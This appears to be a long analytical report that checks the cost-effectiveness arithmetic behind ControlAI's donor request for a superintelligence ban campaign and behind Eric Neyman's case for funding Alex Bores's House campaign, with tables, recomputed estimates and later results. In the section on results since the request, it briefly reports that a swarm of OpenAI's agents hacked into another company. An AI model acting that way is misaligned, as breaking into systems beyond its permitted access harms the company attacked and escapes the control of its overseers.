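In ControlAI's 2026 request to donors, Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with $50 million a year, which they call a long shot. With around $500 million a year, they put it at about 30%. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, six to work with state legislators, teams in every G7 country and at the EU's institutions, and a large advertising campaign. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, so even this would be a big expansion. Miotti and colleagues say the $50 million figure is very rough and could be anything from $30 million to $80 million.

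### Where the probabilities come from

The authors don't calculate either probability. The footnote that puts them down "mostly" to gut feeling names six barriers that ControlAI would have to pass:

1. It keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. The low-end estimates in its plan, such as ad impressions per dollar, hold up.
3. Its approach works at about $50 million a year, and it can keep raising that much if a treaty takes more than a year.
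4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the US and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively, and public debate stays on the subject.
6. An international ban follows. Either the major powers, including the US and China, join because it serves their interests, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter everyone else from building superintelligence.

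The footnote gives no probability for any single barrier. If all six are equally likely to go well, each needs a probability of about 68% for the total to reach 10%, and about 82% for the total to reach 30%. (Each probability assumes that ControlAI has already passed the earlier barriers.) Modest changes to these inputs have a huge effect on the total:

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all six |
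|---|---|
| 82% | 30% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 56% | 3% |
| 38% | 0.3% |
| 18% | 0.003% |

The barriers aren't equally hard. Suppose a reader gives the first three a 90% chance each and the next two 50% each. To reach 10% overall, the reader must then give an effective ban a 55% chance once the public and several governments are on board. If the reader thinks that chance is only 10%, the total is 1.8%. People who disagree about ControlAI's odds probably disagree mostly about the last barrier, over which ControlAI has the least control.

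The 30% estimate for $500 million a year is harder to defend than the 10% estimate for $50 million. The extra $450 million could do a lot to make superintelligence a prominent issue, but it would do less to bring China into a treaty, and faster growth would put more strain on ControlAI's culture. If the money improved only the fourth barrier, the chance of passing that barrier would have to triple, so it could be no higher than 33% at the smaller budget. The other five would then need to be at about 79% each. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that the simple models they use for $50 million break down at $500 million. At that scale, ControlAI would probably have run out of people whom advertisements alone can mobilize, while word of mouth would begin to help. Miotti and colleagues still give a probability for the larger budget, although they call modeling the net effect in advance "a fool's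 errand".

### What a percentage point costs

The first $50 million raises the chance of a ban by ten percentage points, at $5 million each, and the next $450 million adds 20 more, at $22.5 million each. By ControlAI's own figures, a dollar given after the first $50 million buys less than a quarter as much as an earlier one. Both costs are calculated as if the chance of a ban without the money were zero.

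They are also prices per year of spending, and the authors don't say how many years they have in mind. They hope to win "in the next few years", and their third barrier allows for a campaign of more than one year. A reader asked whether the 10% referred to one year of funding or several. If 10% is the total chance after four years of funding, each percentage point costs $20 million. If each year of funding brings a separate 10% chance, four years give a 34% chance, and each point costs about $5.8 million. A donor could ask ControlAI which it meant.

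### Lawmakers

ControlAI has good data on the early steps in its causal chain. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers, and about half of the UK lawmakers it briefed later supported its campaign. More than 110 UK lawmakers supported it in total. These figures are not quite consistent. At least 100 of the 279 were in Canada and Germany, so at most about 180 were in the UK, and half of 180 is only 90. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, or the success rate may be higher than half. Neither explanation would reflect badly on ControlAI, but a reviewer who wants to apply the rate to other countries should ask for the actual counts.

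The rate may also fall as the campaign grows. ControlAI began by writing to every UK lawmaker, and those who agreed to meet were probably more open to its message than those who did not reply.

A bigger problem is that a lawmaker could sign ControlAI's UK statement and still vote against a ban. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but its only demand is that the government deliver the "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" it has promised. Signatures are therefore a weak measure of support for a treaty.

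Miotti and colleagues are proud that their goals are easy to count. They write that a recent graduate could take charge of one of these metrics and increase it, with no danger of self-deception. That is too confident, because people who chase a number often lose sight of its purpose. When a reader asked how ControlAI guards against this, an author answered that it had changed its goals before and had already moved from counting signatures to a more ambitious metric, the number of public declarations.

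In the US, about one staff member met 18 members of Congress in five months, or 3.6 a month. At that rate, 18 advocates would meet 65 a month and need about eight months to meet all 535 members. The authors say they would have the capacity to do it in three to six months, which would require each new advocate to get between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many meetings a month as the first. An author told a skeptical reader that new hires should do at least as well as the first ones because they inherit a tested pitch and a list of supporters. ControlAI's experience in Canada supports this. One person with no background in policy briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. But 18 advocates would be competing for meetings with the same 535 people, some of whom will refuse to meet any of them. The authors also say it is unclear how often the advocates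 would be talking to staffers instead.

### Emails and advertisements

ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2% of them, or 3,600 people, contact their lawmakers when it asks. With $50 million, it expects to have two million supporters within a year, of whom 40,000 would act at the same rate. The authors think it safe to assume that the rate won't fall by a factor of ten. If it did, only 4,000 people would act, barely more than today, so the value of a longer list depends heavily on how committed the new subscribers are.

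The advertising forecast is the easiest part of the request to recompute. Miotti and colleagues assume that ControlAI spends $16 million on advertisements and that a thousand impressions (showings of an ad) cost $3 to $23 on YouTube, with an average of about $9. They get 700 million to 5.3 billion impressions, and the division is right. But they also forecast about 2 billion impressions in the US alone, while a footnote assigns only 60% of the advertising money to the US. If the $16 million is a worldwide total, the US share is $9.6 million:

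| Price per thousand | Impressions for $16 million | Impressions for $9.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $23 | 696 million | 417 million |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 3.2 billion |

If the $16 million is instead the US share, worldwide advertising would cost about $27 million, more than half of the whole budget.

The low end of the range matters because the second barrier requires the low-end estimates to hold. The authors say that every US adult would see the ads at least three times, but that figure assumes 800 million impressions. At their lower bound of 417 million, the average adult would see the ads about 1.6 times. They also think a person has to see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it. At ten showings each, 417 million impressions could get a single message across to about 42 million people, or one US adult in six.

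That would still be a lot of people, and ControlAI has shown that it can buy attention. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Views are only a proxy, though.

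### From public awareness to a treaty

No comparable data exist for the rest of the chain. Miotti and colleagues argue that most people haven't heard about extinction risk, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana are expensive because each side has to outspend the other, but almost nobody wants to go extinct. They therefore think a ban is achievable with a budget "at least an order of magnitude smaller" than those of other campaigns on major issues.

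The comparison is a bit generous. The cited issue campaigns cost about $400 million (abortion), $220 million (a California ballot measure on gig workers) and $185 million (marijuana), or roughly four to eight times ControlAI's proposed budget. Those campaigns also concerned laws within one country.

The argument also assumes that lawmakers who hear about the danger will agree that it is real. They could oppose a ban because they think superintelligence won't cause extinction, or because they think a rival country will build it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. It also cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.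 The fourth barrier therefore looks high, since existential risk would have to overtake job losses and then most other political issues.

Much milder proposals already face organized opposition. Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed a recent surge in donations to a backlash against pro-AI political committees, which were spending to defeat candidates who favor regulation. A reader asked ControlAI whether its estimate accounted for AI companies lobbying more if ControlAI became well funded. An author replied that the industry already spends on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars and would spend more regardless, and that ControlAI could grow a hundredfold while the industry could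 not. This is plausible, but the reply implies that ControlAI would face a much richer opponent.

A reviewer could get some evidence on the last barrier by listing past campaigns for international prohibitions and counting how many succeeded. The authors don't attempt this. The record would probably be mixed. Nonprofits helped bring about the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the US, Russia and China never joined it. A superintelligence treaty without those three countries would fail unless its members could stop them from building superintelligence.

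### The dispute over the headline

ControlAI originally posted its request to an online forum under the title "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI" (artificial superintelligence). One reader strongly objected that the only argument for the headline was the footnote about gut feeling. The reader thought the plan itself was reasonable, but saw nothing in the post to explain why $500 million a year would give a 30% chance instead of 3%, 0.3% or 0.003%. After ControlAI changed the title, the reader withdrew the objection to it.

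The reader was right that the post doesn't separate these figures, and a donor needs to know which is closest to the truth. Suppose a ban would reduce existential risk by five percentage points and one year of spending is enough. If $500 million buys a 30% chance of a ban, it reduces risk by 150 basis points at $3.3 million each, which is less than the lowest benchmark, NunoSempere's $5.4 million. At a 3% chance, each basis point costs $33 million, and at 0.3% it costs $333 million. At 0.003% it costs $33 billion, about ten times the price at which NunoSempere would reject any project.

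Another reader defended the original title, arguing that people on the forum use gut probabilities all the time to express how confident they are, and that the new title, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, is slightly more sensational. A critic replied that anyone who sees a probability in a title expects an argument for that number rather than its square or square root (1% or 32%, for 10%).

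Both have a point. The new title removes an unsupported number, but it also removes the useful information that ControlAI's leaders expect to fail. A gut probability belongs in a funding request because donors should know what the applicant believes. But in a headline it appears without the footnote explaining where it came from, and the price next to it makes it look calculated.

The authors gave three defenses of the number itself. One was that two of them had guessed independently and both came close to 10% and 30%. Their agreement rules out little beyond a slip by one person, because the two work for the same organization, rely on the same theory of how political change happens, and have both chosen to spend their careers on this plan. If that theory is wrong, both guesses are wrong in the same direction.

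Another defense concerned the missing calculation. One author had assigned a probability to each barrier, but worried that people can push the total as low as they like by adding steps to the chain. The author set the calculation aside and used an intuitive estimate, which by then had dropped a bit. The worry is legitimate. If someone splits a barrier with a 68% chance into two equal steps, each step should get about 82%, but people often don't raise their estimates enough. Giving both steps 68% results in 46% for the pair, and giving 68% to each of ten barriers instead of six results in a total of about 2% instead of 10%. A chain can also leave out alternative routes to success, although ControlAI's sixth barrier includes one. But none of this is a reason to withhold the probabilities. If ControlAI published them next to its intuitive answer, readers could see which barriers they disagreed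 about and whether the intuitive answer was higher than the product. The authors did invite readers to make their own estimates from the list.

Finally, the authors argued that public opinion is chaotic and that any model of it, however structured, ultimately rests on gut guesses. This is true of the treaty, but some guesses are still better than others. A structured guess can include a base rate, and other people can correct one part of it without throwing out the rest.

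### The request for a forecasting record

Another reader thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances and asked for a forecasting record that would justify trusting them. Someone else considered this request close to concern trolling (obstruction disguised as helpful advice). This person argued that skill in prediction markets might have nothing to do with running a nonprofit, and that a dishonest applicant could fake a record by opening many accounts and presenting only the luckiest one. They added that making founders build a reputation on such sites would waste their time and favor insiders.

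These are good arguments against requiring prediction-market scores, but the first reader hadn't asked for those. Any record would do, such as annual reports showing that ControlAI's past forecasts of its costs and results had usually been accurate. This would take little work for an organization that already counts everything. ControlAI could predict how many members of Congress it will brief in the next six months and how many will speak publicly about extinction risk, then publish the results. Predicting meetings accurately wouldn't show that its odds of a treaty are right, but repeatedly missing its targets would be a strong reason to lower those odds. Donors can also consult the outside forecast for ControlAI from the exercise with 18 proposals.

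### Whether the campaign could backfire

Some readers thought the money could do harm. One pointed out that warnings about AI risk had already led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicted that politicians would react as the founders had, by trying to get the technology first. This reader thought governments were only dimly aware that AI could be a superweapon and that ControlAI would be alerting them to it, and wanted a mass movement strong enough to overrule political leaders. Another reader said that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and that the plan was worth a shot. The reply was that politics had also created nuclear weapons, and that "worth a shot" suits bets with little downside.

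An author replied that the examples prove little, because Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei an AI researcher, and both carried on with their jobs. Democratic governments spread decisions across many people, which should favor caution if those people understand the danger. The authors also argued that superintelligence wouldn't empower whoever built it, because they would lose control of it. This may be correct, but a government would have to believe it, and one that accepted only that AI will be immensely powerful might well race to build it.

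The 10% estimate doesn't account for this possibility. Suppose again that a ban would reduce existential risk by five percentage points. A 10% chance of a ban then reduces risk by half a point on average. If the campaign also has a 20% chance of adding one point of risk by encouraging a race, that adds 0.2 points on average, and the campaign still reduces risk by 0.3 points overall. But if the chance of a ban is only 3%, the benefit falls to 0.15 points and the campaign does more harm than good. The 20% is made up, but a reviewer who lowers ControlAI's odds should also check whether the campaign would then increase risk overall.

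One author rejected this kind of accounting altogether. In this author's view, everyone will almost certainly die without a global ban, and no plan for getting a robust one works without mass awareness, so there is no point in adding up the possible side effects. The reasoning holds for people who share the premise, because a race can't add much to a risk that is already near 100%. It doesn't hold for a donor who puts the risk at 10%. (One commenter who put it at 1% to 5% supported the budget anyway, on the basis of a calculation from world GDP.)

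### Results since the request

By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers, according to its *Superintelligent AI*, and had more than 30 supporters in Canada. In the UK, it won about 110 supporters in the 14 months to January, or about eight a month, but then only about two a month, reaching slightly over 125 by August. Growth may have slowed because ControlAI had already won over the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade, or because it had moved staff to other work.

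Legislation came sooner than many skeptics would have expected. On September 8, Alex Sobel, a member of the UK Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced US bills that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both countries at a time of growing fear that AI systems would escape human control.

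ControlAI deserves some credit for the momentum, but it is hard to say how much. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shared its own draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. Miotti also credits events that ControlAI had no part in. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had just resigned, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company.

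The bills are a long way from a treaty. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the US proposal long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and both versions were in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that Trump seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning and wanted to use it for AI in general. Even so, a president who refuses to rein in AI at all is unlikely to lead negotiations for a ban, so the sixth barrier looks no lower than before.

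These events could raise the chance of a ban while making a donation to ControlAI less valuable. Suppose the chance was 1% without the extra money and 10% with it, and the events of September raised these figures to 5% and 12%. ControlAI could then truthfully advertise a higher chance of a ban, but the effect of funding it would have fallen from nine percentage points to seven. Donors should therefore ask for the probability of a ban both with and without the extra money.

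## Alex Bores: a donation said to be 25 times better than the alternative

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced a run for the US House of Representatives on October 20, 2025. The same day, Eric Neyman, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), asked people who worry about AI to fund the campaign. He estimated that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that a win would lower existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. At that marginal rate, a win costs $8.5 million and a basis point costs $4.25 million, which is less than NunoSempere's minimum of $5.4 million. Neyman didn't think $8.5 million would guarantee victory. In December he called the donation about 25 times better than giving to a standard AI safety charity.

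Neyman chose Bores because of the RAISE Act, a New York bill that Bores had sponsored and pushed through the legislature against heavy lobbying. The version the legislature passed required companies that spend over $100 million training a model to report safety incidents and follow a safety plan. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed a weaker version in December.

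### What a percentage point of winning chance costs

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary is sure to win the seat. Neyman therefore only had to model the primary:

1. A vote costs $300 in advertising, so $300,000 buys 1,000 votes.
2. There is a 1.6% chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes. The $300,000 therefore buys 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 each.
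3. Money given in 2025 does twice as much good as money given in 2026, which lowers the price to $95,000. On launch day the factor is 2.5 and the price is $75,000.
4. Donations to Bores provoke some spending against him, which makes them 10% less effective. The final prices are about $105,000, or $85,000 on launch day.

A reader can recompute all of this from the appendix. The final prices are correct, but at the third step Neyman mistakenly writes that he is dividing $210,000, when his results come from dividing $190,000. Applying the 10% discount to $190,000 gives about $210,000, so the number may be left over from a draft that took the steps in a different order.

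The 1.6% is harder to explain, because the simplest version of the model gives only 1.2%. Suppose the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Bores has a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top two and, if he does, an even chance of being the one who narrowly loses. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, which raises the figure to 1.2%.

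Neyman called this version very naive and used it only as a rough check. His 1.6% comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of vote shares that add up to 100%. He set the averages at 35% for Assembly member Micah Lasher, 25% for Bores and 15% for city council member Erik Bottcher, with the rest spread among other candidates, and chose an amount of variation that seemed right to him. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45% of the simulated elections, and the same adjustment for turnout raises that to 1.6%. If Neyman had used 1.2%, a point would have cost about $135,000 after launch day instead of $105,000, a real difference but a small one compared with the uncertainty in his other inputs.

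The factor for early money came from political operatives, who usually told Neyman that early donations are worth two to four times as much as late ones. Early money helps show unions and politicians that a candidate is viable, and they prefer to endorse people who might win. It doesn't buy more advertising than late money. Neyman used the low end of the range because operatives have a reason to hurry donors. That correction is sensible, but the operatives are still his only source for the factor.

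The 10% discount accounted for attacks that donations to Bores might provoke from a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen had recently created one, Leading the Future, with $100 million to fight AI regulation. Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that it would oppose Bores however little he raised. If it did, Neyman assumed, an extra $1 million raised on launch day would provoke another $300,000 of attack spending. He added a 5% chance that the extra million would cause the group to spend about $2 million on a race it would otherwise have ignored. He counted each attack dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation. The two effects reduce the value of the donations by 6% and 2.5%, and he rounded the total up to 10%.

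### The replication

A little over three weeks after the launch, Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the election model in Squiggle, which can multiply ranges. Neyman had given most inputs as single numbers, and Dickens replaced most of these with ranges based on his own judgment. His version had seven inputs: the cost of a vote, turnout, the spread of possible margins, the chance that Bores makes the top two, the chance that he comes second if he does, the discount for opposing money and the factor for early money. Dickens kept the simple model of margins because he thought the Dirichlet version too complicated for what it added. He found the election model's structure very reasonable.

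The cost of a vote mattered most to the estimate. Neyman started from $100 for a typical primary, based on intuition and numbers he had heard experts mention casually. He tripled it because New York advertising is expensive and the race would be well funded. He admitted that he had no good source, so Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for one. A study by Bombardini and Trebbi put the cost at $145, but it covered general elections from 1990 to 2000. In a randomized trial of campaign mail, Gerber found one changed vote for every 12 households, which would make votes implausibly cheap. A 2024 literature review offered few direct figures. Dickens concluded that $100 and $300 were both about right, but his 50% credence interval spanned a factor of ten. He thought another five to ten hours of work could narrow it.

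Dickens described the inputs ranked second and third in importance, the discount for opposing money and the factor for early money, as "completely made up". He accepted the factor of 2 for early money without researching it and gave it a range of 1.33 to 3. The 10% discount seemed too low to him, but he had no evidence for a better number, so he centered his range on it. He also thought super PAC money was less effective partly because he mistakenly believed that super PACs can't directly advertise for or against a candidate, which Leading the Future later did.

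Dickens's 50% interval for the price of a percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000. Neyman's ran from $40,000 to $170,000, but it was for launch-day donations, while Dickens had used the factor for later ones. Dickens inferred that Neyman's interval for later donations would be $49,000 to $210,000. The low ends are similar, and most of the uncertainty added by Dickens's replication is at the high end.

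The check came too late to help launch-day donors. Neyman apologized for asking people to give $7,000 on the day they first heard of the candidate, and advised them to wait if they felt unready, though waiting would reduce the donation's effect by about 20%. That was fair of him, but if a donation has its full effect only on launch day, there is no time for outside review.

Dickens also pointed out that the model stops at the election, while donors care about preventing extinction. He left the rest "for another day". His work therefore supports the $105,000 figure, within a wide range, but not the 1 in 5,000 figure, and it predates the 25x claim.

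### From a seat in Congress to existential risk

Neyman got the 1 in 5,000 by multiplying four numbers:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Congress's share of those decisions, weighted by importance | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress's AI decisions if Bores is a member | 2% |
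| Allowance for what he might achieve outside Congress | 2x |

The product is 0.02 percentage points. Neyman presented it as his own view and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. He gave reasons for expecting Bores to be influential, but no data for any of the four values. If each value is uncertain by a factor of three, the product would typically be off by a factor of nine, and a basis point could cost anywhere from about $500,000 to $38 million. That range doesn't include any doubt about the election.

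The 2% figure is the boldest of the four. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its influence would be about 0.2%, and Neyman gives a newcomer more than ten times that. He argues that Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority, with the expertise to shape bills that colleagues know little about. He also thought that Bores could get $1 billion for AI safety into a federal budget. This is somewhat plausible, since members who specialize often have influence beyond their one vote. A reviewer could check how often first-term members with a single technical cause have changed major legislation.

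The doubling for achievements outside Congress also deserves a check. Neyman guessed that Bores, once elected, would have a 4% chance of reaching the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. If those offices account for the whole doubling, he would have to do about 16 times as much good in each as in Congress. Other benefits, such as encouraging legislators elsewhere to defy the industry, could account for some of it.

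The estimate also leaves out who would hold the seat if Bores lost. Lasher, the favorite, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). When an interviewer asked Bores during the campaign to name a policy disagreement with Lasher, he couldn't. Bores would surely have given AI more of his time. But if Lasher does half as much good on the issue as Bores would have, the counterfactual effect of a Bores win is half as large and a basis point costs $8.5 million.

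Neyman's multiplication doesn't allow for a harmful effect, but one reader of the post worried that Bores could be worse than an ordinary Democrat. Bores had written about winning the AI race and had called safety the pro-innovation position. The reader feared that such a politician would help pass moderate rules but resist a ban on frontier development, which an average Democrat might accept if the political mood changed. The reader was unsure which effect would be larger, and thought the remarks might be something politicians have to say.

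### How 10 times became 25 times

In December 2025 Neyman wrote that donations to Bores that month were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. He published no calculation. He explained in a footnote that the figure partly reflects his optimism about improving the future in cases where AI doesn't take over. For donors who care only about preventing a takeover, his guess was around 10 times.

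Another of his posts shows how the two figures could fit together. Neyman puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%. He thinks most of the value lies in futures that go extremely well. The value of a project is then:

value = 0.2 × (change in the chance of avoiding takeover) + 0.75 × (change in the chance that things then go extremely well)

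A percentage point on the second probability is worth nearly four times as much as a point on the first. If the Long-Term Future Fund affects only the chance of takeover, getting from 10x to 25x would require electing Bores to add 0.4 points to the second probability for every point it adds to the first. Neyman expects something like this because Bores seemed unusually competent and honest when they met. A donor who doesn't share that impression, or who thinks takeover is much more likely than 25%, should start from the 10x estimate.

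Neither figure can be recomputed without a price for the alternative, which Neyman didn't give. After launch day, his own inputs put Bores at $5.25 million per basis point, so a claim of 25x implies that the Long-Term Future Fund pays about $131 million. Several published benchmarks are lower, and they give very different multipliers:

| Price assumed for the alternative, per basis point | Bores's advantage |
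|---|---|
| $7.4 million (NunoSempere on technical AI safety, from mean risk reduction) | 1.4x |
| $27 million (NunoSempere on technical AI safety, median) | 5x |
| $100 million (Linch) | 19x |

Neyman may have good reasons to think that charities do less than NunoSempere supposes. In his October post, he argued that billionaires had already funded the best technical work, and he expected a Bores win to bring in about $50 million a year in extra government money for technical safety. Over two years that would be $100 million, roughly ten times the $10.5 million that a win cost after launch day. But the $50 million is another guess, and he conceded that the government's grants would be less useful than the best private ones.

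Neyman's comparison with training programs suggests a smaller advantage. He guessed that $8.5 million could create about ten careers in AI governance, and that these would be worse than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of 10. Under the workforce model's estimate of 49 microprobabilities per safety career, ten careers would be worth nearly five basis points, against two for Bores, which contradicts Neyman's ranking.

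A better argument for a high multiplier is based on the limits on who can give to a campaign and how much. Individuals could give Bores at most $7,000, half of it for the general election. Large funders face the same cap, and donor-advised funds, which hold much of the field's charitable money, can't give to candidates at all. *Coming around to political donations*, by a donor who gave to Bores after reading Neyman's analysis, argues that this makes an individual's money unusually valuable in politics. A campaign can't ask a foundation to replace a missing $7,000, as a charity often can. The donor had earlier backed Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who worked on pandemic preparedness and who lost, in the donor's words, "not for lack of funding".

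Donations are also public, which creates a career risk for some donors that the headline multiplier omits. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably rejecting job applicants who had given to Democrats. He estimated a 10% chance that a donation would someday keep a serious applicant from getting a government job if they were a technical researcher, and a 20% chance if they were a policy researcher. He still recommended that most technical researchers give, but he considered it a close call for policy researchers, so the 25x figure can't apply to them. One reader replied that nobody looks up donations, but others strongly disagreed.

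A reviewer who had only the 25x, with no calculation behind it, could reasonably have shrunk it to about 3x.

### The April update

Six months after the launch, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, in line with prediction markets (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). He estimated that another $3,500 would raise that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. In a footnote, he first called this slightly larger than his original estimate. A reader pointed out that it was much smaller, because the original estimate of $85,000 per point works out to a little over 0.04 points for $3,500. Neyman replied that he had meant only that a close finish now looked more likely, and he rewrote the footnote to list what had changed.

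The launch-day factor of 2.5 no longer applied, because no more fundraising reports were due before the primary. A closer race multiplied the value of a donation by about 1.5. Heavier spending by everyone and a slightly lower opinion of campaign spending in general divided it by about 2.5. These changes reduce 0.041 points to 0.0099, close to his new figure. A percentage point now cost roughly $300,000 to $350,000. If a win was still worth two basis points, each basis point cost $15 million to $17.5 million, about four times the October price.

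Neyman thought a win had become more valuable because Bores was now nationally known for his work on AI, and he still recommended the donation over any other. But he didn't publish a new figure for risk reduction or say whether the 25x estimate still held. Anyone who repeated the December claim in April was using an estimate whose best-documented half had changed a lot.

The cost of a vote had risen most. Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, published other estimates shortly before the primary. One came from a Democratic Senate primary in Iowa, where a super PAC spent about $10 million on a candidate who went from trailing by 15 points in the polls to winning by 25. If the money caused the whole swing, each net vote cost about $130. Smith allowed for other causes and suggested $200. One race without a comparison group is weak evidence, but it suggests advertising can shift votes in a primary.

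| Estimate | Cost of a net vote |
|---|---|
| Neyman, typical primary | $100 |
| Smith, Iowa Senate primary | $130 to $200 |
| Neyman, Bores's race in October 2025 | $300 |
| Neyman, Bores's race in April 2026 | $700 |
| Smith, Bores's race in June 2026 | $875 |

The last two rows come from estimates that a $3,500 donation would gain about five and four votes, respectively. Smith thought the same amount had been worth about 25 votes on launch day, including its effect on endorsements.

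Smith also noted that about 2% of primaries for open seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer, a base rate that Neyman's model lacked. Neyman's simple model would put the chance of such a close finish in this race at only about 0.4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because many primaries have far fewer voters than Manhattan's, but the base rate doesn't suggest that Neyman exaggerated the chance of a close finish.

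### What the result shows

Bores lost the June 23, 2026 primary to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes. Lasher received 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%), and won the seat in November. Super PACs spent $27 million on the primary (Our Town Downtown, *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*), or about $250 per vote cast.

The loss is only weak evidence against the 20% forecast, which gave Bores an 80% chance of losing. A reader who had thought 20% and 5% equally likely to be the right estimate should now favor 5% by 54 to 46, because a loss was only slightly more likely under the 5% estimate (95% instead of 80%). A reviewer would need dozens of Neyman's political forecasts to judge whether events he gives a 20% chance happen a fifth of the time. Smith had warned before the vote that people would treat a defeat by 2,000 votes or more as proof that the effort was a mistake,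 although a comfortable win would have made the last donations just as unnecessary.

The vote count is more informative than the defeat. Neyman's simple model gave only a 13% chance of a margin as small as four points, and Bores got about ten points more than Neyman's average guess. This mildly supports the view that the race was worth contesting, although Bottcher had dropped out and outside groups had spent millions on Bores's behalf. Turnout was 107,890 instead of 90,000, and that alone would raise the price of a percentage point by about a fifth. Closing the gap would have cost $3 million if April's price of $700 a vote had held.

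Neyman had guessed that Leading the Future would spend about $2 million against Bores if it entered the race. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts its spending at $8.15 million, and spending by pro-Bores groups with links to Anthropic at $19.26 million. The second figure is doubtful because the two add up to the whole $27.41 million total, yet former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help Lasher, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Either the total omits Bloomberg's money or somebody counted support for Lasher as support for Bores.

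None of this proves that the 10% discount was too low. The discount accounts for opposing money that donations provoked, and Leading the Future may have planned to spend $8 million against Bores whatever he raised. It had named him as its first target in November, and Neyman thought it wanted to make an example of him. But the discount covered only that group. Bloomberg had promised $5 million by April and ended up spending twice that, perhaps partly because Bores's campaign had grown stronger. If every dollar given to Bores provoked a dollar of opposing money that was a quarter as effective, the discount would be 25%, and a point would have cost about $127,000 after launch day instead of $105,000. If the opposing dollar were equally effective, donations would have achieved nothing.

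The attacks may have helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Neyman also believed the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favorable press coverage. But Smith met voters in the street who had turned against Bores because of the ads. Nobody ran an experiment to measure the attacks' overall effect, so the 10% figure is about as uncertain as it was before the election.

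Neyman's 1 in 5,000 counted only the benefits of a win, but a defeat can affect AI policy too. In April Neyman reported that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of Leading the Future, and he expected the group to take credit if Bores lost. After the vote, Leading the Future declined to celebrate. On Encode AI's website, Brad Carson, co-leader of the pro-safeguards group Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and Calvin argued that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of Leading the Future. Both men had wanted Bores to win, so a less partisan test would be to count how many members of Congress sponsor AI safety bills over the next two years, and how many of those had avoided the subject before the race.

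## AI safety videos: ranking channels by minutes watched per dollar

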